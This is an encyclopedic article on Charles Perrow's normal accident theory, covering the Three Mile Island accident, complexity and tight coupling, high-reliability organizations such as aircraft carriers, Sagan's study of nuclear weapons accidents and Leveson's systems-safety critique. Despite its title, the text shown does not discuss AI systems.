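# Normal accident theory and interaction failures in systems that depend on AI

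## Three Mile Island and normal accident theory

Normal accident theory is an explanation from organizational sociology of why some hazardous systems have serious accidents even when competent, careful people run them. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, partly melted down in 1979, and set it out in full in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. Perrow argued that when the parts of a system can affect one another in hidden ways and operators have little time or spare capacity to absorb a disturbance, small failures will eventually combine into an accident that nobody foresaw. He applied the theory to chemical plants, aircraft, ships and weapons as well as reactors, and later suggested that it would fit financial markets and software.

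### The accident of 28 March 1979

Unit 2 at Three Mile Island was a pressurized water reactor. Water under high pressure circulated through the core in a closed primary loop. In the steam generators, it heated water in a separate secondary loop, producing the steam that drove the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer controlled the pressure in the primary loop, and a relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

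The trouble began at about 4 a.m. in the secondary loop, outside the nuclear part of the plant. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*, a mechanical or electrical fault stopped the main feedwater pumps, which supplied the steam generators. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically. A reactor that has shut down still gives off heat because the fission products in its fuel keep decaying, so the steam generators still needed water. Backup pumps existed for this purpose, but someone had left two valves closed after a routine test, and the backup water could not get through. The control panel had lights for these valves, but operators later told the President's Commission that investigated the accident that a maintenance tag had covered one of the lights.

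According to Perrow's *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981), the steam generators in Babcock and Wilcox reactors like this one could boil dry in two or three minutes, whereas two competing designs allowed 15 and 30. That left little time to notice the problem. With no way to shed its heat, the primary loop rose in pressure, and the relief valve opened, as it should have. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and the reactor's cooling water poured out through it as steam.

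The operators did not know this, because the panel showed the valve as closed. The valve had failed once before in Unit 2, when the control room had no easy way to tell its position. The plant then added a cheap indicator, which showed only whether the controls had sent the valve a signal to open or close, not whether the valve had responded. A hot drain pipe could in principle have alerted staff to the open valve, but the valve had been leaking for weeks, so the pipe was already hot. Written procedure required staff to shut a second valve, the block valve, once the pipe passed 130°F. The Commission found that the temperature had been well above that limit and that nobody had shut the block valve.

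A second instrument, the pressurizer level gauge, misled the operators more seriously. The plant had no gauge to show whether water covered the core. The designers had seen no need for one because the reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, so the operators inferred the water level in the core from the level in the pressurizer. That inference holds as long as the loop contains only liquid. Once the open valve had lowered the pressure, water in the core began to boil, and the steam pushed water into the pressurizer, raising the level there while the core was losing coolant.

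High-pressure injection, the emergency supply of cooling water, had meanwhile come on. The operators saw the pressurizer filling towards the top. They had been trained not to let it fill completely ("going solid"), which can damage the plant, so they cut the emergency water back to about half. The main coolant pumps began to vibrate because the pressure was too low, so the operators turned them off as well. The water in the vessel dropped and the core overheated. Perrow writes in his encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* (2001) that more than half of the core melted, and that all of it might have melted without the insight of someone who arrived about two hours into the accident.

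The state of the control room helps to explain why it took a newcomer to recognize the problem. A shift supervisor told the Commission that there had never been fewer than 52 alarms lit. During the accident so many went off that the operators silenced some of them. The computer's printer jammed, and at one point the printout ran an hour and a half behind events. When reactor pressure spiked briefly, the operators blamed a faulty instrument, a reasonable conclusion because several instruments were faulty. Outsiders were also slow to understand the accident. Perrow, writing in 1981, still described a core that "might have melted, rather than just being damaged", and workers did not lift the head off the reactor vessel until July 1984.

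The accident did very little physical harm. The NRC estimates that the roughly two million people living around the plant received on average about 1 millirem of radiation above background, a sixth of the dose from a chest X-ray, and it reports no detectable health effects. Perrow was alarmed instead by how close the plant had come to breaching its containment, and by how small the causes were.

### Four failures, or six, or one bad crew

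The manufacturer's explanation was that one valve had failed, the plant had means of coping with that, and the operators had not followed the correct procedure. The President's Commission spread the blame more widely but still named "inappropriate actions" by the plant's staff as the major cause. Perrow, who had written a paper for the Commission on the organizational side of the accident, concluded the opposite. The essay *High reliability organizations* (2019) quotes the summary he gave in his book: "The system caused the accident, not the operators."

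In support, Perrow wrote in 2001 that four failures produced the accident. Three of them had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the operators could easily have handled any one of them by itself. He does not list the four there, but his 1981 article makes it fairly clear which he meant: the fault in the feedwater system, the closed backup valves, the stuck relief valve and the new indicator. According to that article, the equipment that treats the feedwater had shut the plant down twice before, one operator knew of about five valves that colleagues had found in the wrong position during the short life of Unit 2, and relief valves of the same kind had failed at least 11 times at other plants.

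In *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued a week after the accident, the NRC counted six "human, design and mechanical failures". The exact number is not very important, because it depends on whether one counts the operators' responses as failures in their own right or as consequences of what the instruments showed them.

The main dispute is whether the operators blundered by cutting back the emergency water, and Perrow's answer is good. It looks like a blunder now, but they had to choose before they could know what kind of accident they were in, and the danger they were guarding against, going solid, was real. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had done the same thing in a similar accident in 1977, and experts at the manufacturer shared their fear. The manufacturer's training department said it did tell operators not to cut back the water during a loss of coolant, but that instruction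 helps only operators who know they are losing coolant. After Three Mile Island the manufacturer issued new instructions that favoured keeping the water on. Within months these proved dangerous at another plant, and the manufacturer revised them back towards the old ones. Perrow calls most operator errors in accidents of this kind "retrospective errors", because they become errors only once somebody has worked out what was going on.

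Perrow's argument is weaker when he presents the plant as ordinary. Staff had taken three auxiliary feedwater pumps out of service two weeks before the accident and left them out, in violation of federal regulations. They had also failed to act on the hot drain pipe. Perrow concedes all this but replies that other complex plants and the armed forces have much the same problems. In 2001 he wrote that people at every level of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He was alarmed by the possibility that trying hard would only have delayed the accident. That may be right, but Three Mile Island is not evidence for it if the company did not try hard.

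### Complexity and coupling

In 1981 Perrow wrote of systems whose parts were "highly interactive, or 'tightly coupled'", as though these were one property. In the book he treated them as two, and the theory depends on that distinction.

In the 1999 edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow calls an interaction linear if one part acts on the next in the expected sequence, or if the link between them is at least easy to see. Most interactions are linear. If a crane's cable snaps while its load hangs over a boiler, the operator knows at once what will follow, although nobody planned it. Complex interactions fall outside the expected sequence, and the people on site cannot see or understand them as they happen. Either nobody intended these interactions, or somebody did and the operators have long since forgotten them. Interactive complexity is the degree to which a system allows such interactions.

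Perrow's shipping example involves no advanced technology. The tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, going up the Mississippi near New Orleans, grazed a sunken wreck that some charts put in the wrong place and all of them showed as deeper than it was at that season. The crew felt only a very slight jar, but the wreck had opened a gash in an oil tank where it adjoined the pump room. Oil seeped into the pump room, thinned in the heat, and flowed along a shaft into the engine room, where it evaporated and a spark ignited the vapour. The crew turned water hoses on the fire, which spread the oil. The leak could reach the engine room because the tank was close to it, though no designer had connected the two.

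Closeness heads the list of features by which Perrow tells complex systems from linear ones:

| Complex systems | Linear systems |
|---|---|
| Parts stand close together | Parts stand apart |
| Common-mode connections: one part serves several others | Each connection serves one purpose |
| Subsystems link up with one another | Subsystems are separate |
| Few substitutes for parts and materials | Easy substitutes |
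| Feedback loops | Few feedback loops |
| Many controls, which affect one another | Separate controls, each with one job |
| Operators get information indirectly | Operators get it directly |
| Limited understanding of the process | Extensive understanding |

Several of these properties were present in Unit 2. The operators inferred the valve's position from a signal and the core's water level from the level in another tank, so their information was indirect at the two points that mattered most. There was also a feedback loop. The rising level in the pressurizer led them to reduce the flow of water, which let more of the water in the core boil, which kept the level up. This kind of complexity usually has a purpose. A chemical plant uses waste heat from one stage to warm another because that saves fuel, but doing so links two stages that an assembly line would keep separate. Common-mode connections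 also save resources, but when the shared part fails, everything that relies on it fails at the same time.

Tight coupling is the absence of slack between parts, so that a change in one reaches the others before anyone can step in. Perrow gives a second set of contrasts for it:

| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps come in a fixed order | The order can change |
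| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods will do |
| Little slack in supplies, equipment and staff | Slack is available |
| Buffers and backups exist only where designers put them | People can find buffers and backups by luck |
| Substitutes are few and planned | People can improvise substitutes |

In a loosely coupled system, people who run into something unexpected can usually find a way round it. In a tightly coupled one, with rare exceptions, they have only the safeguards that the designers thought of in advance. One exception was at Three Mile Island, where the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that nobody had designed for cooling a core. One failed quickly and the other lasted for days. Complex interactions are by definition ones that the designers did not think of, so a system that has them and is also tightly coupled will produce problems that its operators are rarely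 equipped to handle. The danger is much smaller when a system has only one of these properties, because people have time to think when a surprise unfolds slowly, and designers can prepare for a fast failure that everybody understands.

Both properties are matters of degree. Perrow stresses that linear interactions predominate in every system, including the most complex. He also stresses that even a simple system has at least one source of hidden links, its environment, because weather or a flood can affect many parts at once.

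### The chart

Perrow plotted about two dozen kinds of system on a chart with two axes, one running from linear to complex interactions and the other from loose to tight coupling.

A nuclear plant is complex and tightly coupled. A dam is just as tightly coupled, since nothing can hold back the water once a wall fails, but it is linear, so people understand what failed. A university is complex and loosely coupled. Its departments, students and rules affect one another in many unplanned ways, which it values. It can also replace an absent teacher, reverse a mistaken decision or let students take courses in a different order. An assembly line is linear and loosely coupled, and a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

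Perrow placed systems on the chart by judgement, and he offers no unit for either axis, so two informed people could put a hospital or a power grid in different places. He cites a 1999 study by Wolf and Berniker that measured complexity and coupling in the petroleum industry, and he reports that it supported the theory, though he is not a neutral source. Systems can also change position. The jet engine is more linear than the piston engine it replaced, and air traffic control became less tightly coupled when controllers gained separation rules and narrow lanes to work with. By Perrow's account, most systems that began in the complex, tightly coupled corner have moved out of it as people gained experience, but in 2001 he worried that new ones were arriving faster. The recent arrivals he listed included global financial markets and "software failures".

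### What "normal" means

The chart is meant to predict system accidents, which Perrow distinguishes from component failure accidents. In a component failure accident, one or more parts fail along a path that people understood in advance, as when a dam wall gives way and the water floods out. The parts may fail in a chain, each bringing down the next, and it is still a component failure accident. In a system accident, several failures interact in a way that neither the designers nor the operators anticipated. Component failure accidents are far more common, and better maintenance, training or management could prevent them. These measures would not prevent a system accident in its pure form, because no one did anything seriously wrong.

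Perrow also called system accidents "normal accidents", and the word "normal" has caused confusion ever since. He meant that a system's design makes such accidents possible, and that no amount of care removes the possibility unless the design changes. He did not mean that they happen often. "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once," he wrote. System accidents are both rare and hard to foresee because several things must combine in just the right way to cause one.

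Perrow's phrasing can suggest that complexity and coupling cause accidents by themselves. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a short piece on aviation, rightly points out that these are states of a system, which lead to an accident only when some event triggers it. At Three Mile Island the trigger was a fault in the feedwater equipment, and Perrow agrees that another trigger would have had the same effect. A complex and tightly coupled system is always vulnerable to triggers that other systems would withstand.

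Normal accident theory is hard to test against safety records. In 1981 Perrow counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years. But in the book he said that the term "normal accident" was not a "statement of frequency". If accidents are inevitable but at no particular rate, any number of years can pass without one, so a good safety record cannot refute the theory and a single disaster does little to confirm it. Researchers can still examine an individual accident and ask whether the failures combined in a way that people had foreseen.

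### Central control and local judgement

Perrow thought complexity and coupling make opposite demands on an organization. If good organization could manage both, his theory would matter less.

A tightly coupled process is fast and allows only one correct sequence, so it needs central control, with someone who sees the whole system giving orders that others carry out immediately and without discussion. Complex interactions start small and in odd places, so they need local judgement from nearby operators, who can make sense of them but must be free to investigate and depart from the rules. A dam can rely on central control and a university on local judgement, but a nuclear plant needs both at once, which Perrow considered "difficult, and perhaps impossible" for one organization to supply.

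Perrow found that, in practice, designers and managers favoured central control and, in risky systems, neglected what operators could contribute. He did not think that simply giving operators more power would solve this, because quick central responses to failures were sometimes useful. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign the system, which would make it somewhat less efficient.

The same tension exists between organizations. A disturbance spreads through a single plant within minutes, but plants, manufacturers and regulators are loosely coupled to one another, and Perrow wrote that loose coupling "muffles warnings". Coupling the whole industry tightly would not solve this problem, because utilities were already sending the NRC some 2,000 legally required reports of significant events a year, and it had no reasonable system for analysing them.

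Others deny that the dilemma is as hard as Perrow claimed. Researchers on high-reliability organizations hold that training, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level can keep even such systems safe. The systems engineer Nancy Leveson, who analyses the same features of accidents, is also more confident than Perrow was that these systems can be kept safe.

### What Perrow did not claim

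Perrow said explicitly that his theory is not a general account of technological disaster, though readers often take it for one. Four of the best-known disasters since the book's first publication are the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the reactor explosion at Chernobyl, the oil spill from the *Exxon Valdez* and the gas release at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, which killed between 4,000 and 10,000 people. He wrote that none of them was truly a system accident. Designers, managers and workers had made large mistakes in each case, and all four were avoidable.

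This restraint makes the theory more useful, because a category that included every disaster would not help explain any of them. But its boundary is hard to draw. Princeton University Press's description of *Normal Accidents* cites Chernobyl, where operators were testing a new safety system, to illustrate how precautions can create new kinds of accident, a mechanism the theory describes. Perrow also thinks the management of Three Mile Island fell short of a real effort, so one could ask why he counts that accident as normal but not Chernobyl. His implicit answer rests on a difference of degree. At Three Mile Island the failures were trivial and their interaction caused the damage, while elsewhere the mistakes were large enough to cause it by themselves.

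A system accident does not have to be a catastrophe. After Bhopal, the US government found that American plants had released chemicals 17 times in 20 years with the same catastrophic potential, but none of these releases met the other conditions for a catastrophe, such as a dense population nearby with no warning. Perrow concluded that it is very hard to kill thousands of people at once, and suspected that this was one reason societies keep building risky systems.

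Perrow also came to doubt that the world was one tightly coupled system. Many people had feared that computers unable to handle the date would fail together at the start of 2000. Many did fail, but the failures stayed isolated and did not spread, for example, from cash machines to power plants. Perrow called it "a very reassuring event". He concluded that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems, such as one plant, one aircraft or part of the world's financial network, and that the links between such systems may be loose enough to stop a cascade.

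### Threat models and lists

Safety engineers usually begin with a threat model rather than with complexity and coupling. A threat model is an account of how harm could occur, which they use to decide what to guard against. An enumerated threat model is a written list. Each hazard, attack or accident sequence on the list gets its own safeguard or test, and anything not on it gets none.

The nuclear industry of the 1970s trained its operators for accidents that designers had anticipated, which generally had a single major cause. It had a separate category for complex accidents but left it out of the training because, as Perrow notes, nobody can train for the unanticipated. The President's Commission found that the NRC's design review concentrated on equipment labelled "safety-related", and that items without the label needed no review, no backup and ordinarily no inspection. At Unit 2, the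 relief valve did not have the label because the block valve was behind it, and the block valve did not have it because the relief valve was in front. Each decision makes sense for one valve considered alone, but together they left the route by which the coolant escaped off the list of safety-related equipment.

If Perrow is right, an enumerated threat model cannot include a system accident, because an interaction that someone has written down is no longer unanticipated. But an interaction missing from the operators' training may have been foreseen by someone else. An engineer at another utility had described much of the Three Mile Island sequence in a memo before it happened. Such documents are easy to overrate in hindsight. Perrow warned that investigators will always find something that can pass for an unheeded warning, and that accident inquiries never visit the plants where the same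 conditions were present and nothing went wrong. A later accident should therefore count as foreseen only if someone had written down the particular interaction beforehand, and not just the parts that failed. If nobody had, it is still necessary to ask whether anyone could have.

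## Aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear weapons

Perrow held that good management can delay a system accident but cannot rule one out. In 1984 three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organizations that looked like exceptions: Todd La Porte, a political scientist who had flown for the Marine Corps; Karlene Roberts, a psychologist; and Gene Rochlin, a physicist. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, La Porte got the team aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers. They also studied air traffic control and the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric. They came to call these high-reliability organizations, meaning ones that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents over long periods.

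### Landing jets on a ship

A carrier launches and lands jets on a short deck that moves with the sea, among fuel, bombs and running engines. The crew is young and largely inexperienced. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, reported that almost the entire crew changed about every forty months. Manuals described individual jobs but rarely explained how to fit them together, and probably no one in the Navy knew all the tasks.

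The crew coped with turnover by training constantly. Long-serving chief petty officers taught the officers who outranked them, and sailors who had served on other carriers shared what they had learned there. Rochlin and colleagues attributed some of the safety to the turnover itself. Newcomers questioned established practices and old chiefs defended them, which prevented the complacency that a stable routine can produce.

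The ship often ran on formal orders, as the researchers had expected, but flight operations did not. Officers from different units settled the next day's flying by arguing in person and by phone, and rarely needed a superior to decide. Events on the deck moved too fast for the chain of command, so even the lowest-ranking sailor there had the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger. Superiors might criticize the decision afterwards, but they did not punish a sailor for being wrong and often congratulated him in public for being right.

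Perrow doubted that one organization could combine central control with local judgement, but the Berkeley group thought that a carrier did so by switching between them, following rank most of the time and deferring to expertise when the pace rose. La Porte and Paula Consolini described a similar shift among air traffic controllers in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). When traffic built up in one controller's sector, experienced colleagues gathered round to help watch the screen. In most other ways the controllers worked quite differently from the carrier crews. They had long training and stable teams, and rules such as keeping aircraft five miles apart kept them well within safe limits.

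Rochlin and colleagues' best estimate of an error rate comes from the arresting gear, the cables that catch a landing aircraft by its tailhook. Four engines control the cables, and a separate team sets each one by hand for the weight and speed of the incoming aircraft. Too heavy a setting can pull the tailhook out, and too light a setting can let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening for a mistake. In April 1987 the USS *Enterprise* took its 250,000th landing, after about a million settings, and had no record of losing an aircraft to a setting error. Experienced crew estimated six or seven serious errors across the whole fleet in twenty years. From this they put the error rate at about one in a million, roughly the chance of a mid-air collision on a domestic airline flight.

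That comparison overstates the carriers' safety. The collision figure is per flight, but the gear figure is per setting. Each landing requires four settings, so the rate is about four in a million landings, and a wrong setting is only one of many ways to lose an aircraft. Crews also did not report errors that somebody corrected in time, so the gear figure does not show how often the first setting was wrong.

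### Five habits

Karl Weick, an organizational theorist who joined the Berkeley researchers early on, wanted to explain what people in such organizations do from moment to moment. In a 1999 paper, summarized in Psych Safety's *Organizing for High Reliability*, he, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld called the answer "collective mindfulness". Weick and Sutcliffe later set it out as five habits in a book for managers, *Managing the Unexpected*. Many of the book's cases come from business, including the 2008 collapse of the bank Washington Mutual, but the carrier study offers an example of each habit.

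Preoccupation with failure means treating small anomalies as possible signs of something worse. Experienced carrier crew listen to the constant radio chatter during a landing mainly for departures from routine, and they react to these almost at once. Reluctance to simplify means refusing to treat an odd event as a familiar one. On the carriers, the running argument between young officers and old chiefs kept even standard procedures open to question. In a counterexample from *High reliability organizations*, senior NASA managers dismissed a foam strike during the launch of the space shuttle *Columbia* because earlier debris strikes had done no harm.

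Sensitivity to operations means people with authority follow the work as it happens. In the carrier's Combat Direction Center, where fairly junior officers make crucial decisions, several other people are "just watching" at any time, keeping track of one another's jobs. Commitment to resilience means preparing to carry on after something goes wrong. Most carrier officers can do several jobs besides their own, so a reserve team can take over if a unit fails. Deference to expertise means letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank, as when a junior sailor stops flight operations.

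It is harder to show that these habits cause the safety. The carrier study came closest to an experiment when the Navy cut one ship's pre-deployment training by two weeks to save money. The crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea, and Rochlin and colleagues judged that the risks to people and equipment were visibly higher. This is a judgement by eye about one ship, but it suggests that the training mattered.

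### Sagan and the nuclear arsenal

The political scientist Scott Sagan looked for a case on which the two schools would disagree. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he drew predictions from each and compared them with the history of American nuclear weapons.

| | High-reliability researchers | Perrow |
|---|---|---|
| Safety as a goal | Leaders can put it first | It competes with other goals |
| Redundancy | Backups make a reliable whole from unreliable parts | Backups add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk-taking |
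| Authority | Local decisions allow quick, flexible responses | Complexity calls for local decisions, tight coupling for central ones |
| Training | Constant drill produces the right responses | Nobody can drill for an accident that nobody has imagined |
| Learning | Organizations learn from accidents, near misses and simulations | Blame, secrecy and bad reporting get in the way |

Sagan chose the nuclear arsenal because it should have favoured the high-reliability school. No nuclear weapon had ever gone off by accident. National leaders cared a great deal about preventing an accidental war, and the people who handled the weapons lived under military discipline, apart from civilian life. If Perrow's mechanisms appeared even there, they probably operated elsewhere too.

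Around midnight on 25 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that the Air Force would hold no practice alerts at that level of readiness, and they believed that war had begun. A call to Duluth revealed the mistake, and somebody drove a car out to stop the aircraft as they started down the runway.

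The wiring fault was a latent defect that did no harm until a sabotage alarm rang. The ban on drills was meant to prevent confusion, but that night it meant the pilots could not assume the alarm was a drill, which would have been the most likely innocent explanation. An engineer could have foreseen each of these problems separately, but was unlikely to consider them together.

Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) describes another event of that week, taken from the book. An Atlas missile at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California was ready for a test flight when the alert began. Crews there put nuclear warheads on other missiles and then launched the test missile as planned. Nothing malfunctioned and everyone did their job, but the Soviet Union might well have read the launch as the start of an attack.

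The accident that bears most on redundancy happened near Thule, Greenland, in January 1968. The United States relied on a radar there to detect missiles coming over the Arctic. Such radars were fallible, and according to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an early long-range radar had given a missile warning when the moon rose. If contact with Thule was lost, commanders would also need to know whether an attack had destroyed it or a communications line had broken. The Air Force therefore kept a B-52 bomber circling near the base so that its crew could check on it and report. On 21 January a fire broke out on the bomber, which was carrying four nuclear bombs. The crew bailed out, and the aircraft crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion.

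Sagan asked what commanders would have seen if the bomber had hit the radar station instead. Both the radar and the aircraft sent to check on it would have gone silent, just as if Soviet missiles had struck. Planners knew that bombers crash and that radar links fail, and they had sent the bomber in case the link failed. The danger was that the bomber, which was the backup, could cause both failures in a single crash.

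Sagan began his research believing that a serious nuclear accident was only a remote possibility and that redundancy gave adequate protection. He changed his mind on both, and in some respects became more pessimistic than Perrow. Military discipline could do harm, because loyalty to a unit encouraged people to conceal its errors. The organizations' own interests also made it difficult for them to learn. The book describes cover-ups, bombs that vanished from the official histories, and an unstable pilot who deliberately turned on both arming switches for the weapons on his aircraft. The Defense Department's own assessment of military operations in the Cuban crisis, however, praised the professionalism of the forces.

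Sagan attributed the problems he found to "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than to incompetence. Political leaders had demanded weapons that would always work and would never have a serious accident. In the closing passage, which *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces, he wrote that the military had done worse than people knew but better than they could reasonably have expected. Perrow was delighted with the book and thought Sagan had brought the theory of accidents "much closer to maturity".

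Sagan showed that safeguards interacted in ways their designers had not intended, and that organizations hid what they should have studied. He could not show how close any of these events came to catastrophe. The car on the runway at Volk Field is an example of the resilience that Weick and Sutcliffe recommend, and a reader sympathetic to their view could find other cases throughout Sagan's book in which somebody noticed a problem and stepped in.

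### When a backup helps

Sagan's bomber is one of a group of accidents caused by safety measures. The standard example is the Fermi reactor in Michigan, a demonstration plant cooled by liquid sodium. Its builders had fitted pieces of zirconium inside the reactor as an extra safety feature. In 1966 one piece broke loose and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, partly agree with Perrow, accepting that redundancy adds complexity and encourages overconfidence. For instance, NASA managers launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in cold weather partly because each joint had a second O-ring behind the first, but the cold weakened both.

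Redundancy depends on the parts failing independently. Suppose a pump fails once in every 100 times it is needed. If a second pump fails independently at the same rate, both fail once in 10,000 times. Now suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a maintenance mistake. Both then fail about once in 900 times, and adding a third pump with the same weakness reduces this only to about once in 1,000. A common-cause failure of this kind nearly brought down an airliner flying out of Miami, which lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the O-rings off each engine's oil plugs.

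The carriers' arresting gear is designed to avoid this problem. The four engines are in different compartments and separate teams set them, so only a mistake in the tower could make all four settings wrong, and the crew had added further checks there. Perrow was right about backups that share or introduce a hidden weakness, and the Berkeley group was right about people checking one another for ordinary slips.

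Dulac and colleagues say that Perrow was too pessimistic because redundancy was the only engineering remedy he considered. Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a safe one, simplify or decouple the design, or use connectors that fit only one way. They can limit the harm from an accident without knowing its cause, as lifeboats do when a ship sinks. The criticism is unfair, because Perrow also recommended redesign, and both sides accept that it reduces efficiency somewhat. They disagree about how often a safer design will still do the job at a price people will pay.

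### Were the carriers hard cases?

The engineers' complaint about the Berkeley group is more serious. Nancy Leveson and three colleagues had made it in 2009 in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, which shares most of its argument with the later paper. It argues that the group never studied the kind of system that worried Perrow. Air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it. They divided the sky into sectors that barely interact, and they kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. So Perrow would have predicted the good record of these organizations.

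The critics then quote La Porte and Consolini, who wrote that such organizations operate with "nearly full knowledge of the technical aspects of operations". Perrow defined interactive complexity by the absence of such knowledge, so the critics conclude that high-reliability organizations, as La Porte and Consolini describe them, are not complex.

This argument works better for air traffic control than for carriers. The people on a carrier may know almost everything about the machines, but Rochlin and colleagues insisted that nobody knew how all the tasks fitted together. One ship tried to install a computer system that required nearly complete knowledge of the ship's operations, which the researchers thought was almost impossible to obtain. One researcher, experimenting with the model used to plan aircraft parking, jammed the model deck so badly that on the real one the crew would have had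 to push an aircraft overboard to clear it. The deck, at least, seems fairly complex and fairly tightly coupled.

Leveson and colleagues are more persuasive about why local authority works. A sailor on deck may only decide to stop a landing, which is nearly always safe in open sea with little traffic. Breaking off a landing at a crowded airport is less reliably safe. In some near misses, pilots who broke off landings came too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Each pilot's choice was sensible, but the danger lay in the layout and procedures, which no pilot could see in full. Letting the person on the spot decide is good advice where there is a safe state to fall back on, but much weaker advice where stopping can cause a different accident.

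The critics also say that safety came easily to these organizations because it was their purpose. The Navy can cancel a training flight in bad weather, but a factory has to sell something, and NASA was under such pressure to finish the space station that it gave its shuttle staff screensavers counting down the seconds to the deadline. The carriers were under more pressure than this argument suggests, as the cut in training shows. Rochlin and colleagues also worried that the Navy was reluctant to admit, until very late, that it was unready. The *Enterprise*, which had supplied the record of a million settings, hit Bishop Rock off San Diego in peacetime, during an exercise that combined two usually held separately. Dulac and colleagues nevertheless cite the grounding as evidence that combat conditions undermine high reliability.

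### Reliable parts, unsafe systems

Leveson and her colleagues think both schools made a more basic mistake by treating reliability and safety as the same thing. A part is reliable if it does what its specification requires, while a system is safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. The loss of the *Mars Polar Lander* in 1999 shows the difference. When the spacecraft unfolded its legs during descent, the movement produced a brief false signal, as engineers knew it would. The software took this for contact with the ground and shut down the engines. The spacecraft fell to the surface and was destroyed, although every part had worked to specification.

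Organizations can fail in a similar way. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen analysed the 1987 capsizing of a car ferry off Zeebrugge, Belgium. Different people had decided on the ship's design, the harbour's design, the handling of cargo and passengers, and the timetable. Each decision could look reasonable to the people who made it, but none of them knew how it would combine with the others.

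The distinction has practical consequences. Making each person and part more reliable would not have saved the *Mars Polar Lander*, and no list of its possible component failures would have included the accident. An analysis of how the legs and the software affected each other could have found the problem, and Leveson's method, STPA, looks for such interactions. The distinction also counts against Perrow's definition of an accident as a kind of failure. But his idea of an unforeseen interaction does not depend on that definition, and the lander is a fairly good example of it.

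### What would count as evidence

In 1990, Roberts proposed that an organization counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not. Dulac and colleagues reply that almost any organization would meet this test. A hazardous plant could in principle fail at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so a plant with a disaster every day would pass. In practice, the Berkeley group used more sensible measures, such as collisions per number of aircraft movements. Still, the critics are right that a fair comparison uses rates for a given activity over a common period, and they add that carrier landings have a relatively high accident rate.

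US Navy figures show 776 naval aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015, but they do not adjust for how much the Navy flew in each year. The Navy also changed more than its organization. For example, it introduced the angled flight deck, which lets an aircraft that misses the cables take off again instead of hitting those parked ahead. This is decoupling, because it gave pilots an alternative they had lacked.

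Leveson and colleagues also cite accident rates against Perrow's theory. He classed nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident in more than sixty years and airliners rarely crash. Mining, lower on his chart, has always been dangerous. This objection is weaker than it looks, because Perrow's theory covers only system accidents, and a mine roof collapse is usually a component failure. They also say that refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates although Perrow ranked manufacturing low, but he classed chemical plants as complex and tightly coupled.

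Sixty years without an accidental nuclear detonation is also limited evidence of safety. If nothing goes wrong in *n* independent trials, the most that can be concluded with 95% confidence is that the chance per trial is below about 3/*n*. That limit is three in a million after a million arresting-gear settings, but 5% a year after sixty years of nuclear weapons, counting each year as a trial. An arsenal with a 1% chance of an accidental detonation each year would have about a 55% chance of going sixty years without one. The high-reliability researchers therefore have strong evidence about mishaps that could happen many times a day, but Perrow was concerned with events so rare that no organization has operated long enough for anyone to measure their rate.

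Perrow also admitted, in a footnote that Leveson and colleagues quote, that he might have judged the complexity and coupling of some systems from a rough idea of how often they had accidents. If so, the chart would almost inevitably match the accident record. He suggested trying the scheme on systems he had not included, with more rigorous concepts.

A fair test would begin there. Engineers would use the designs of individual plants, not whole industries, to score them on complexity and coupling before anyone looked at the accident records. Researchers would then compare plants with similar hazards by counting system accidents per year of operation, or near misses if accidents were too few. If the complex, tightly coupled plants did no worse than the rest, Perrow would be wrong about what makes a system dangerous. The 1999 study of the petroleum industry that he cited as support was a step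 toward such a test.

High-reliability researchers picked organizations that were already safe and described what they did, so they could not know whether organizations with bad records did the same things. Roberts acknowledges in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that the units they studied were parts of larger organizations and did not necessarily represent them. A better test would be for an outsider to rate many organizations with the same technology on the five habits, then count their later accidents. If the highly rated organizations had as many accidents as the others, the habits would not be what keeps carriers safe.

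Later reviewers have mostly found the theories imprecise. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in *The Limits of Normal Accident Theory* (1999) that Perrow's concepts were too vague to measure and that his theory explained very few accidents. In 2001 he denied that Three Mile Island was a normal accident, arguing that management failures, especially in passing on information, explained it well enough. The earlier accident at Davis-Besse supports his argument, though Perrow distrusted warnings identified in hindsight.

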